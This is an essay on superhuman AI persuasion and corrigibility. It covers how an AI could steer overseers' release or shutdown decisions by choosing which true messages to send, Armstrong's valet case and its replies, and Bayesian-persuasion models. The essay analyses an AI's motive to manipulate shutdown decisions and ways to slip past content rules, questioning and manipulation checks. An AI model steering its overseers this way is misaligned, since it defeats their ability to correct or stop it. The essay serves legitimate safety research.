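# Superhuman persuasion and the line between informing and manipulating

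## The question, the terms and the basic argument

Superhuman persuasion means changing people's minds or behaviour more reliably than the best human persuaders can under the same conditions. It is a concern in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, partly because many plans for managing advanced AI leave certain decisions to people, such as whether to release a system, retrain it or switch it off. Those people may rely on AI systems for much of what they know. An AI that predicted human reactions far better than people do might lead them to whatever decision it selected. It might do this while saying only true and relevant things, in which case someone checking its messages for lies or pressure would find nothing wrong.

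Technical research on AI systems that accept correction is relevant to the problem, as is the philosophical debate about what separates persuading people from manipulating them.

### Overseers and the point of asking them

An overseer is a person entitled to approve, correct, retrain or shut down an AI system. Correction is any change the overseer makes to the system, whether by retraining, restricting, replacing or shutting it down. An AI is corrigible if it accepts and assists correction and does not resist or subvert it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion with four requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the failure, and it must stay correctable even when it builds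 new systems or modifies itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also allows a broader sense, in which a corrigible AI helps keep its developers or users informed and in control. That sense comes from Paul Christiano's 2017 essay, also titled *Corrigibility*.

Soares and colleagues put manipulation on the list because they expected a motive for it to arise by default. If an agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, then outcomes usually score higher when the agent keeps pursuing that function than when programmers stop it or give it a different one. In their simplest model, the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Suppose a manipulative first move loses the agent some utility but makes a press less likely. The move is worthwhile whenever the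 added chance of staying on, multiplied by how much more utility the agent gets from running than from shutting down, exceeds the utility lost multiplied by the chance that nobody would have pressed the button anyway. Today's language models are not maximisers in this strict sense, so the result identifies a possible motive but does not show that any real system has it.

Obedience alone does not remove the danger. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, imagine a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Such a chatbot could ignore an instruction to stop, or it could shape the conversation so that the instruction never comes. Carey and Everitt therefore combine three conditions:

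- Obedience: the AI shuts down whenever the person requests it.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the AI continue has a worse expected result than stopping it.
- Caution: shutting the AI down does no harm on average, which keeps it from making itself indispensable.

They prove that an AI that meets all three conditions does the person no harm on average. Without vigilance, the proof fails no matter how obedient the AI is.

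An overseer's approval is likewise worth having because the overseer would have refused if the system had been faulty. If an AI can get approval either way, people who rely on that approval are no safer than they would be without it. The decision therefore has to be the overseer's own, because it protects people only so far as it depends on the overseer's judgement of the facts. Informed consent in medicine is a close parallel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree far less about which kinds of influence are manipulative.

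### Persuasion, manipulation and steering

An overseer who refused to hear anything from the AI would be safe from its influence but badly informed, so some influence has to be acceptable. The usual line is between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and manipulation, which bypasses or subverts their judgement. However, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that some authors use "persuasion" for both, while others keep it for influence that works through reasons.

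Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion has transparent goals, supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They consider manipulation always harmful as a process because it disregards the person's right to deliberate. Its outcome is also harmful if it works and the resulting change is bad for the person. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, draw much the same distinction but add that researchers disagree about how to apply it.

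True messages can be hard to classify as informing or manipulating. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation sorts most philosophical theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Suppose an overseer reads an accurate, relevant report, thinks it over and approves the system. The overseer has reasoned, every sentence in the report is correct and nobody has applied pressure, so the report isn't clearly manipulative under any of the three families. Yet the entry allows that selecting accurate information can itself be manipulative.

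*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes one such case. Anna is arguing with Bob about abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position, though she believes he would be wrong to. She deliberately leaves them out and argues honestly from other true premises. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it usually wrongs Bob, who would want to decide on all the evidence he considers relevant and has not agreed to let Anna filter it. The method also fails what Breakey calls a sunlight test, because it would stop working if Anna explained it.

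Breakey's definition of rational manipulation has exceptions that matter for AI. A salesperson or politician may present only one side, because listeners expect it, and a speaker short of time may lead with the points she thinks strongest. An AI summarising ten thousand pages of test results for a busy overseer always has to be brief, so it could shape the overseer's decision through emphasis alone without meeting Breakey's definition.

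The *verdict* is the decision or belief that the listener reaches after hearing the AI. *Steering* is a neutral term for choosing messages because of the verdict they are predicted to produce. Since the term describes how a message was selected, one of two identical messages can result from steering while the other does not. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses "intent" in a sense close to this. It attributes intent to a system that can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, and stresses that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.

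Influence can occur without steering. *Artificial Influence* (2023) uses "AI persuasion" for any process by which AI systems change their users' beliefs. It cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not intend this. Steering can also be benign, as when a teacher picks the example most likely to make a pupil understand.

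Two kinds of rule could limit an AI's influence on its overseers. A *content rule* restricts what a message may say or do, for example by requiring it to be true, relevant and free of pressure. A *choice rule* restricts how the AI chooses among the messages that satisfy the content rule, for example by requiring a random choice or forbidding the AI to consult its predictions of the overseers' verdict. An inspector can check much of a content rule by reading the message and looking up the facts. A choice rule is harder to check because the inspector needs to know what else the AI could have sent and why it didn't. Some rules don't fit neatly into either kind. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, prohibits creating false impressions through selective emphasis, but an inspector can't judge whether emphasis is selective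 without knowing what else the AI could have emphasised.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. On any decision of some complexity, many different messages are true, relevant and free of pressure.
2. They do not all lead the overseer to the same verdict.
3. A sufficiently good predictor of human reactions can tell which message leads to which verdict.
4. The AI has to send one of these messages or stay silent, and silence has predictable effects too.
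5. So the AI's choice can settle the verdict while every message it sends passes inspection.

Equally true messages can have different effects even when no advanced AI is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than that 10% die. The two statements carry the same information, and a surgeon who gives both still has to choose which to give first.

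That example also suggests a defence of steering: if every message pushes the listener somewhere, there is nothing wrong with choosing the push. The entry's reply is a story about a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into one another. Jones uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. The reply seems right, but it leaves a practical difficulty. An AI could not follow a rule against having any influence on its overseer, so a workable rule has to distinguish among ways of choosing that influence.

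Human advisers have always had to choose which true things to say, but they could not reliably foresee how a particular listener would react. An AI could, which would make it different in kind from a human adviser. This premise is the most open to doubt, since people may be hard to predict even for a very capable system. The conclusion is also limited: the AI *can* settle the verdict, and only if some permissible message leads to the verdict it wants. Where the evidence is overwhelming and the overseer already knows it, perhaps no true message would secure approval. The overseer is more vulnerable when the decision is close or when they have no other source of information.

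### A thousand true messages

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much depends on prediction. An AI seeks an overseer's approval and can send any of a thousand permissible messages, all equally true. Their chances of winning approval follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The AI predicts each message's chance, and its predictions have a correlation of *r* with the real chances, where 0 means guesswork and 1 means perfect foresight. It sends the message with the highest predicted chance.

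Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the largest of *n* normal draws can be expected to stand above the mean. In standard deviations, it is about (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 3.24 for a thousand draws. The best-looking message therefore has a prediction some 3.24 standard deviations above average. Part of that lead is luck, because a message can top the list through an error in its favour, and on average only the fraction *r* of it is real. The expected gain in the chance of approval is

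*r* × 10 × 3.24 percentage points.

With weak predictions, at *r* = 0.2, the AI gains 6 to 7 points, raising the chance of approval to about 56%. At *r* = 0.9, it gains 29 points, raising the chance to 79%. An AI designed to get a refusal could use the same predictions to send the message predicted to be least persuasive, lowering the chance to 21%. The thousand messages are the same in every case and equally true. The gain is larger at *r* = 0.9 only because the predictions are better, which an inspector cannot see by reading the chosen message.

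A content rule can limit the AI's gain if it removes most of the differences in *effect* between the messages it permits, which is much harder than making them all true. Suppose a stricter rule removed nine messages in ten, regardless of their effect. The best of the remaining hundred would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and at *r* = 0.9 the AI would still gain 22 or 23 points. If the rule instead made the messages more alike, so that the standard deviation fell from 10 points to 2, the gain would drop below 6. Picking a message at random, the simplest choice rule, would hold the chance of approval at 50% on average however good the predictions became, but it would also prevent the AI from choosing the clearest or most useful message.

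A high approval rate is fine if the system deserves it, but steering also raises the rate for faulty systems. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the average message wins approval 65% of the time for a sound system and 35% of the time for a faulty one. Approval is then nearly twice as likely for the sound system. If steering adds 29 points to both, the rates become 94% and 64%. Approval is then only about one and a half times as likely for the sound system, so other people can learn less from it about whether a system is sound.

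Some of the model's assumptions favor the AI. One is that the thousand messages are independent draws, when many would be near copies of one another. Another is that a correlation found across ordinary messages still holds for the extreme one at the top of the list. The model measures the gain from the average permissible message, but it could instead be measured from the *baseline*, which is what the listener would have believed, wanted or decided without the AI's message. Neither is a neutral standard of correctness. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are improvements, such as learning the news.

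### What remains to be settled

The argument leaves three questions open, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, but out-persuading experts is far from being able to secure any verdict at will. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, considers that kind of power in a thought experiment about an hour's conversation with an AI.

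If superhuman persuasion does exist, content rules may fail to constrain it. Soares and colleagues gave a reason to expect this before anyone could test it. They argued that if an agent is penalised for deception but still has a motive to mislead its programmers, it will search for ways to do so that the definition of deception does not cover. Choosing which truths to tell would be an obvious one. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem in training, where attempts to make models produce true outputs can backfire by rewarding subtler deception that is harder to detect. Christiano is more hopeful. He argues that predicting whether someone is being misled is fairly easy, and easier than devising the deception, so an AI that acts on its overseer's preferences should be able to tell that the overseer would object. That may well be true of lies, but it is less clear for selected truths,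 where philosophers who know all the facts of a case still disagree about whether anyone was misled.

Choice rules, unlike content rules, address how an AI selects its message. But they require some way of knowing how it made that selection, and they take away part of what makes a good adviser useful. An adviser who is not allowed to consider how a listener will react may also be unable to tell which explanation the listener will understand.

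## A valet chooses which photographs to show: Armstrong's case and the replies

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines an ageing billionaire deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews in his will. He asks his valet for the family photo albums to look through as he decides, but there are too many to finish. The valet can change what he remembers, and who inherits, by putting a few good or bad pictures of one grandnephew on top, even though every picture is genuine.

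Armstrong was criticising Paul Christiano's plans for safe AI, which rely on corrigibility in the broad sense, meaning that the AI helps its user and keeps the user in control. The valet has the same job, and Armstrong asks what it would take to do it properly.

### Why a fair sample is not enough

Armstrong regards stacking the albums as plainly manipulative. He suggests it would be much better for the valet to bring a representative cross-section of the pictures, and better still to ask what criteria the billionaire wants to use and bring a cross-section relevant to them.

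To see how far this helps, suppose there are two nephews with 200 photographs each, 120 smiling and 80 sulking. The billionaire has time for 20 of each nephew. A valet who picks freely can show one nephew smiling in all 20 and the other in none. If the valet draws at random, each nephew will be smiling in about 12, although in roughly four draws out of ten, one will be smiling in at least three more photographs than the other. The valet can remove this luck by picking exactly 12 smiling and 8 sulking photographs of each, but somebody first has to decide to balance smiles. The same 40 photographs might still give a lopsided impression of which nephew was kinder or visited more often.

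The remedy therefore depends on the billionaire's criteria, which Armstrong then makes uncertain. Suppose the billionaire claims to care only about whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it with gentle coaxing. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him, whether to select for flattery anyway if the coaxing fails, and whether the valet may use manipulation if nothing else will get him to admit the truth. In another version, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he is seriously wrong about what he was like then. It is unclear whether the valet should defer to the man as he is, as he was, or as he believes he was.

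In the hardest version of the case, there are no nephews. The billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could focus on administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or push him towards effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways of giving that do the most good. Each approach would fit the billionaire's initial ideas, but each could leave him with different values. Showing him a representative sample doesn't help, because nobody has settled what it should represent. Asking him for his criteria doesn't help either, because those are what he wants from the valet.

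Overseers could easily end up in this position. Someone who has to approve an unfamiliar kind of AI system may need an AI to explain what a good safety test for it would be, and whoever explains the standard can strongly influence whether the system is judged to meet it.

### The pleasant hour

Armstrong accepts that an AI could learn to avoid obvious abuses such as tricks, threats and false information. He considers this pointless if the AI can get the same result by subtler and more agreeable means. He concludes that if an AI can convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour of conversation, then no list of incorrigible behaviours is complete, and there is no such thing as corrigible behaviour.

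He therefore thinks corrigibility needs a definition in terms of outcomes, one that compares what the person has come to do, believe or value with an idealised version of what that outcome should have been. To meet this standard, the AI would have to do almost all the work of establishing what people truly value, and Armstrong asks why it should not then pursue those values directly. He still sees a use for weaker measures, such as making an AI's answers informative and accurate, while people work on the larger problem. At best, he thinks, such measures turn the AI's influence into a random walk. For example, photographs drawn at random would still affect the person's will, but the valet would not choose the direction.

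Armstrong's conclusion about lists is convincing if the list contains only content rules. But a list could also contain a choice rule, such as a ban on steering, and the pleasant hour might well break that rule. Armstrong considers the AI's visible methods and its results, but not its reasons for saying what it says. The replies to his post are mostly about those reasons.

### Asking the AI what it is trying to achieve

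Christiano replied that it doesn't matter how pleasant the conversation is. If asked whether he wanted his AI to try to make him value something without his knowledge, he would say no. An AI that acted on his preferences would therefore have reason to avoid such a conversation, even if no list mentioned it.

Christiano also proposed a test in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it is trying to get the user to believe some claim, the user tells it not to influence his beliefs in ways he doesn't currently endorse, and it changes its behaviour. If it gives a dishonest or unrepresentative answer, the user asks related questions and probably notices an inconsistency. An AI that was steering the user would have to construct an elaborate web of lies to get through the questioning. Christiano likes the test because he sees a clear line between such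 lying and corrigible behaviour. He thinks the test could serve as a definition even if people seldom ran it.

Christiano's reply works well on the simplest version of the valet's case. If the billionaire asks why these pictures are on top, an honest answer reveals the scheme. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative dialogues with language models, describes manipulation as covert optimisation for an objective that the user hasn't consented to and has no reason to suspect. On that description, honest disclosure makes the valet an open advocate for one nephew, and the billionaire can ask to see the other pictures. Christiano's reply therefore shows that a content rule against lying can also constrain which messages the AI selects, if the overseer may question the AI about its aims. This works only if the AI can report its reasons accurately and the overseer asks a question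 that a steering AI can't answer truthfully without revealing that it is steering.

Armstrong doubted the second condition. If asked what it is trying to achieve, the AI could answer that it is trying to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specifies. Armstrong remarked that this "wouldn't even be a lie". An honest valet and a scheming one could both give the same answer. This shows that truthful answers to general questions aren't enough, though more specific questions could still work. The billionaire might ask whether he would be looking at the same photographs if the valet had preferred the other nephew, which is hard to answer both vaguely and truthfully. But he has to think of asking, and an AI that predicts him well will know whether he is likely to.

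Armstrong also pointed out that the test helps little in the charity case, where the AI has to work out the billionaire's preferences. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that motive still mattered there. In Shah's example, the AI talks to the billionaire about administrative costs. This is incorrigible if the AI does so to make charities easier for itself to evaluate, and corrigible if it does so because it has noticed that the billionaire is very frugal. The billionaire hears the same words either way. Shah conceded that corrigibility is hard to test in such a case, but thought that developers could train an AI to have the right motives.

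### An honest adviser with a bias

Wei Dai, whose comments on an earlier post had prompted Armstrong to write about corrigibility, raised a different difficulty. In Dai's example, the AI tells the user there is a good chance he ought to value X and offers to lay out the most important arguments for and against, and the user agrees. The AI is completely honest, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it gives some types of argument too much weight and others too little. It also works hard to make its arguments easy to understand, which has the side effect of making them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as he likes, get honest answers, and still end up believing something false. Dai thought the same could happen with a belief about facts or a choice of strategy.

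This AI would rightly pass Christiano's test, because it has no hidden aim. Dai's example therefore shows that honesty about aims doesn't make a verdict reliable, which is a serious limitation for oversight. If an AI has a blind spot about a fault in its own design and clearly explains why the design is sound, the overseer may acquire the same blind spot. The overseer's approval then adds little to the AI's own opinion. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) covers non-strategic persuasion, such as a model's hallucinations, as well as strategic persuasion, such as lying, partly because both can lead to worse decisions and may be hard to tell apart in practice. It still expects strategic persuasion to matter more for safety, to the extent that it exists.

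Dai then asked whether the AI should answer to the user as he was before the conversation or as he is now. Christiano chose the current user. He had hoped that corrigibility would be a "basin of attraction", meaning that a roughly corrigible AI would accept corrections that made it more corrigible, and only the current user can supply those corrections. Dai objected that once the AI has talked the user into a mistake, the user will no longer object to it, so nothing corrects either of them. Small errors could then accumulate. If a user had only a vague idea of how his values should develop, the AI's tendencies would determine most of that development.

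Christiano replied that he wanted an AI that helped people in the way they wished, so that they were no worse off than if they had reflected in the normal way. He wasn't hoping for one that eliminated moral error. He agreed with Dai that protecting people from drifting values was a separate problem from corrigibility, but gave it lower priority. He suggested that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries may have done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they never endorsed. Dai expected AI to have a much greater effect than any other change in communications technology, because AIs would probably mediate most conversations between people. Neither had evidence that could settle the disagreement, but they agreed that an AI could be corrigible in Christiano's sense and still lead its user to a wrong conclusion.

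### Whether accurate prediction is already manipulation

Christiano and Shah assume that trying to change someone's mind differs from knowing what will change it. A commenter had already denied this in 2014, in *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, a forum thread about an imaginary AI called Albert. The commenter argued that anyone who can reliably predict how you will act on each of their possible replies cannot avoid manipulating you, because even plain information will influence you in a way they foresee. On this view, presenting a conclusion on slides instead of in plain text would be manipulation if the AI knew that the response would differ.

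Another participant raised a practical version of the problem. An AI that wants anything from its programmers, even information about their values, might always be optimising over their predicted reactions, and someone had suggested that safety systems should suspend an AI as soon as it began doing so.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain algorithms, gives a fuller argument in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). An ontology is a view of what exists and what causes what. Byrnes argues that in the everyday ontology, people trace an action back to somebody's free will and treat that will as having no causes of its own. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back through Ahmed to Bob, so they say that Bob manipulated him.

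This way of thinking runs into trouble when people consider what causes their desires. Byrnes gives the example of ghrelin, a hormone that an empty stomach releases. Someone who thinks about its effect on their appetite may feel slightly like a puppet. The more confidently one can predict a person's action from such causes, the less the action seems to be the person's own. All human desires have causes, so Byrnes argues that the idea of manipulating someone becomes less coherent the better one can model them. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't ask whether they are respecting the pile's wishes, and Byrnes suspects that increasingly competent AIs will come to see people in a similar way. If so, a rule against manipulation would not restrain them much.

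He adds that people tend to call an interaction "counsel" if it seems good to them and "manipulation" if it seems bad. People skilled at changing others' desires usually call this inspiration or leadership. An AI with a desire not to manipulate could likewise shift people's norms gradually while classing each step as helpful counsel. Byrnes currently guesses that no definition of manipulation is precise and robust enough to build into an AI, and he criticizes several technical substitutes.

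Byrnes may well be right about where the everyday idea comes from, but the distinction might have another basis. Some commenters on his post gave compatibilist answers, which hold that a choice can be free even though it has causes, for instance when those causes are the person's own reasons. One commenter described deception without mentioning free will: A tells H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H incorrect beliefs, and H acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A. Byrnes allows that well-defined ideas may overlap with a muddled one, and says he only wanted readers to take seriously that manipulation might have no well-defined counterpart. The commenter's definition covers a good deal of manipulation, but it doesn't clearly cover the valet. As another commenter noted, someone can change what a listener does by selecting truths that only make the listener's beliefs more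 accurate. After seeing 20 genuine photographs of each nephew, the billionaire may hold no false belief about either.

A person's approval can distinguish informing from manipulating only if we also specify when they must give it. Byrnes says the person should ideally judge beforehand, since a brainwashed person is by definition happy with the result. Bengio and colleagues report that rational persuasion is commonly described as honest, rational argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically, and the word "authentically" has to exclude the brainwashed. Consent in advance is more informative than approval afterwards, but it isn't conclusive. One commenter argued that consent turns manipulation into therapy or coaching, and another replied that some people who consent to these later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them.

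### The teacher and the valid proof

Suppose a teacher shows her class a valid proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and she knows her pupils well enough to predict that every one of them will accept it. The 2014 commenter's view wrongly implies that she is manipulating them. The proof easily meets the condition that Akbulut and colleagues set for rational persuasion, since it convinces the pupils only if it survives their scrutiny. She can predict their reaction because she knows they can follow the steps.

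Adele Lopez makes a more moderate proposal in *realized this is basically just a behaviorist genie*. She thinks a simple request is fine, but that using a complete model of someone's mind to phrase it so that they do exactly what one wants crosses an important line. She suggests limiting how good an AI's model of human minds can be. That could be a sensible precaution, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with steering. If the teacher used a complete model of each pupil to find where in the proof that pupil would get stuck, the proof would be just as valid and more of the class would understand it. A reply to Lopez makes a similar exception for teaching and coaching that people have explicitly asked for, as long as there are no hidden extras.

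It isn't always wrong to select evidence for the verdict it will produce. If a teacher has six valid proofs and picks the one she predicts will convince the most pupils, nobody has reason to complain.

But the teacher can't use valid proofs to convince the class that there are only finitely many primes, because no valid proof of that exists. The valet can use the same albums to get the money for either nephew. If the facts stay the same and only the adviser's wishes change, the teacher can still prove only the same conclusions, but a different nephew may inherit.

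In the invented figures for the thousand messages, the chance of approval differed by 30 percentage points between a sound system and a faulty one, but by 58 points between an AI that aimed for approval and an equally good predictor that aimed for refusal. Someone who learned only that the overseer had approved would therefore have learned more about the AI's goal than about whether the system was sound.

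This test applies to the method of persuasion, not the persuader's general abilities. The teacher's valid proof would be just as good if she could also talk her pupils out of the theorem with a fallacy. Likewise, an overseer could be safe with a very persuasive AI if the content rule allowed it only valid proofs. But few of an overseer's important questions can be settled by proof. The evidence on whether a system is ready for release, for example, is usually mixed, so an AI may be able to support either answer by selecting true, relevant parts of it.

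One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests testing instead whether the outcome depends on the listener. An AI that wants everyone to choose pink ponies will adapt its arguments to each person, so one can predict where the conversation will end without knowing who is listening. An AI that gives real counsel will lead different people to different choices. This test suits decisions about a person's own life or money, but it fails for the theorem, where the whole class ought to reach the same conclusion. The commenter acknowledged that intelligent people would sometimes converge given enough helpful advice. For questions of fact, it matters more whether the verdict would have changed if the facts had been different.

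An adviser seems to be at fault when it chooses what to present in order to produce a particular verdict, and the same method would have worked about equally well for the opposite one. Prediction makes such selection reliable. The ability to produce either verdict is not wrong in itself. A doctor may be able to talk a patient into or out of an operation and never use that ability to decide for the patient. On this account, Dai's honest adviser is mistaken but not manipulative, because it chose its words for clarity and would have presented X the same way even if it had foreseen that the user would reject X.

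Another commenter turns this into an aim for AI systems, which would try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments without trying to influence what they conclude. Byrnes wants an AI that resembles a "disagreeable nerd", who notices where people are confused and keeps improving the explanation until they see the point. But a further comment points out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also fits that description. The aim would rule out steering, but an overseer would still need a way to catch an adviser's honest mistakes.

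### Asking the AI to report its steering

An AI that can predict people well enough to steer them could also use its predictions to warn them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as most dangerous when people don't fully realise how or why it is shaping their judgement. A report from the AI could make people more aware of that influence.

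A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests telling the AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulation, and to ask the user about any borderline cases. An AI that liked pink ponies would have to disclose that it planned to keep emphasising how wonderful they are, and the user could permit or forbid this. Shah had proposed something similar for the charity case, writing that the AI would ideally tell the billionaire about all the approaches it expected to convince him and ask which he would endorse.

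In reply to the pony example, another commenter argued that a capable AI could ensure that the user never asked the awkward question, or that somebody else asked it. The AI could look for ways to influence the user that neither the user nor its own internal check for manipulation would detect. The first commenter answered that an AI whose strongest motive was to follow instructions would put its full intelligence into the check and would not want to get round it. That is plausible, but it assumes an AI that is already largely corrigible. Self-reporting could help such an AI avoid steering the user by accident. If an AI wants to steer the user, self-reporting can at most force it to lie, as in Christiano's test, and someone then has to catch the lie.

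Byrnes's point about approval also affects what an overseer should ask an AI. An AI that regards everything it does as counsel could sincerely report that it had manipulated nobody. A safer question is which other messages it considered and what decision it expected each to lead to. The valet would then have to say, for instance, that he had left out forty pictures of one nephew sulking, and that if he had put them on top, the other nephew would probably have got the money. In the charity case, the billionaire might learn that he would favour animal charities if the lesson began with suffering and medical research if it began with costs, which he could not learn from either lesson alone. He could then hear both, or wait before changing his will.

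Such reports take time to read, and the AI also chooses their wording. A second AI equally good at predicting the billionaire could check the valet's account, but it would need to see all the albums, not only the pictures on top.

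## A prosecutor who never lies: formal models of choosing true evidence

If the billionaire in Armstrong's story knew how his valet picked the photographs, he could allow for it. Economists have worked out how much that would help, using models in which a sender chooses what evidence a listener sees. The listener in most of these models is perfectly rational, so these models show what a sender can achieve by selecting true evidence, without exploiting weaknesses in human reasoning.

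### Sixty convictions from thirty guilty defendants

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially think there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if she comes to think guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows which investigation he chose and that he chose it to get a conviction.

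Without any investigation, the judge acquits everybody. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate one. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant and also a fraction *q* of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it then incriminates 30 guilty people and 70*q* innocent people, so the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is

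30 / (30 + 70*q*).

If the investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and a fraction *q* of the 70 innocent ones, the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is at least one half as long as 70*q* is no more than 30, so *q* can be as high as 3/7. At that point the investigation incriminates 30 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, and the judge convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, knowing that they are innocent. If *q* were any higher, her belief that an incriminated defendant is guilty would fall below one half, and she would convict nobody. So a rational judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

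The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. After the investigation she is still right in 70 cases, because she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones. An overseer could end up in the same position if an AI designed safety tests to get a system approved, even if it reported every result honestly.

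The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions, because a rational judge's possible beliefs after seeing the evidence, weighted by their probability, must average to the belief she started with. If she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. In the example, her belief in guilt ends at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in 40, and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% is the original 30%. More generally, if a judge starts from a belief *p* and convicts only at a belief of *t* or more, the chance of conviction can't exceed *p*/*t*, which here is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the judge required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions in 100, and only about three of those people would be innocent.

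A demanding standard therefore protects a listener who has no control over the evidence. The protection is weak when the decision is close. A listener who starts out 45% sure and needs to be 50% sure might say yes nine times out of ten. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication would serve the prosecutor better, as long as the judge is rational and shares the prosecutor's starting belief.

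The prosecutor also benefits from the all-or-nothing verdict. When the investigation clears a defendant, the prosecutor loses nothing, because the judge would have acquitted that defendant anyway. If the judge could instead set a sentence in proportion to her belief in guilt, the average sentence would be the same whatever the prosecutor investigated. Similarly, a system can probably steer an overseer less if she extends its permissions gradually, as her confidence grows, than if she makes a single decision to release it.

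### When the judge does not know the rule

These limits hold only if the judge knows how the prosecutor investigates. Some institutions provide that knowledge. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention clinical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling patients if they want a major medical journal to consider the results. The limits hold even if the prosecutor is allowed to hide results, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he tells her.

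Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forensic test incriminates every guilty person and one innocent person in ten. The judge thinks the prosecutor ran it once, so an incriminating result raises her belief in guilt from 30% to 81%, and she convicts. But he ran twenty independent tests and reported only one, choosing an incriminating result if he had any. For an innocent defendant, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so the prosecutor gets a conviction in about 91 cases out of 100. Every report is true, but the probability of guilt after an incriminating one is only 33%, and a judge who knew about the other nineteen tests would acquit.

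The overseer in the earlier example of a thousand messages was in much the same position, because she responded to each message as if nobody had selected it.

If an overseer's beliefs drift steadily towards what the AI wants, the AI may be steering her, or she may just be learning from somebody better informed. She should expect new evidence to leave her beliefs unchanged on average, but somebody who starts from different beliefs can expect it to shift hers. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people start from different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer, on average, to his own starting point. If the prosecutor has good reason to think guilt 60% likely, he expects his investigation to incriminate 77% of defendants, while the judge expects it to incriminate 60%. An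 AI that knows more than its overseer should likewise expect honest evidence to move her towards its own view.

### True observations that lead to a worse choice

A commenter in an online discussion of manipulation gave an example in which more accurate beliefs lead to a worse decision. A learner choosing between options A and B expects A to return 1 and B to return 2, with a standard deviation of 1 around each estimate. The true returns are 1/2 for A and 2/3 for B, so the learner overestimates both but correctly prefers B. Someone then shows it many genuine results from B alone. The learner correctly concludes that B returns about 2/3, but it still expects A to return 1, so it switches to A.

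It doesn't take much evidence to cause the switch. Suppose that individual results also have a standard deviation of 1. After *n* results that average 2/3, the learner's estimate for B is

(2 + 2*n*/3) / (1 + *n*),

which falls below 1 as soon as *n* is greater than 3. Four results are enough. By then the learner overestimates B by only 0.27, down from 1.33, and it is no more wrong about A than it was before. Its picture of the world has improved, but its choice now earns 1/6 less.

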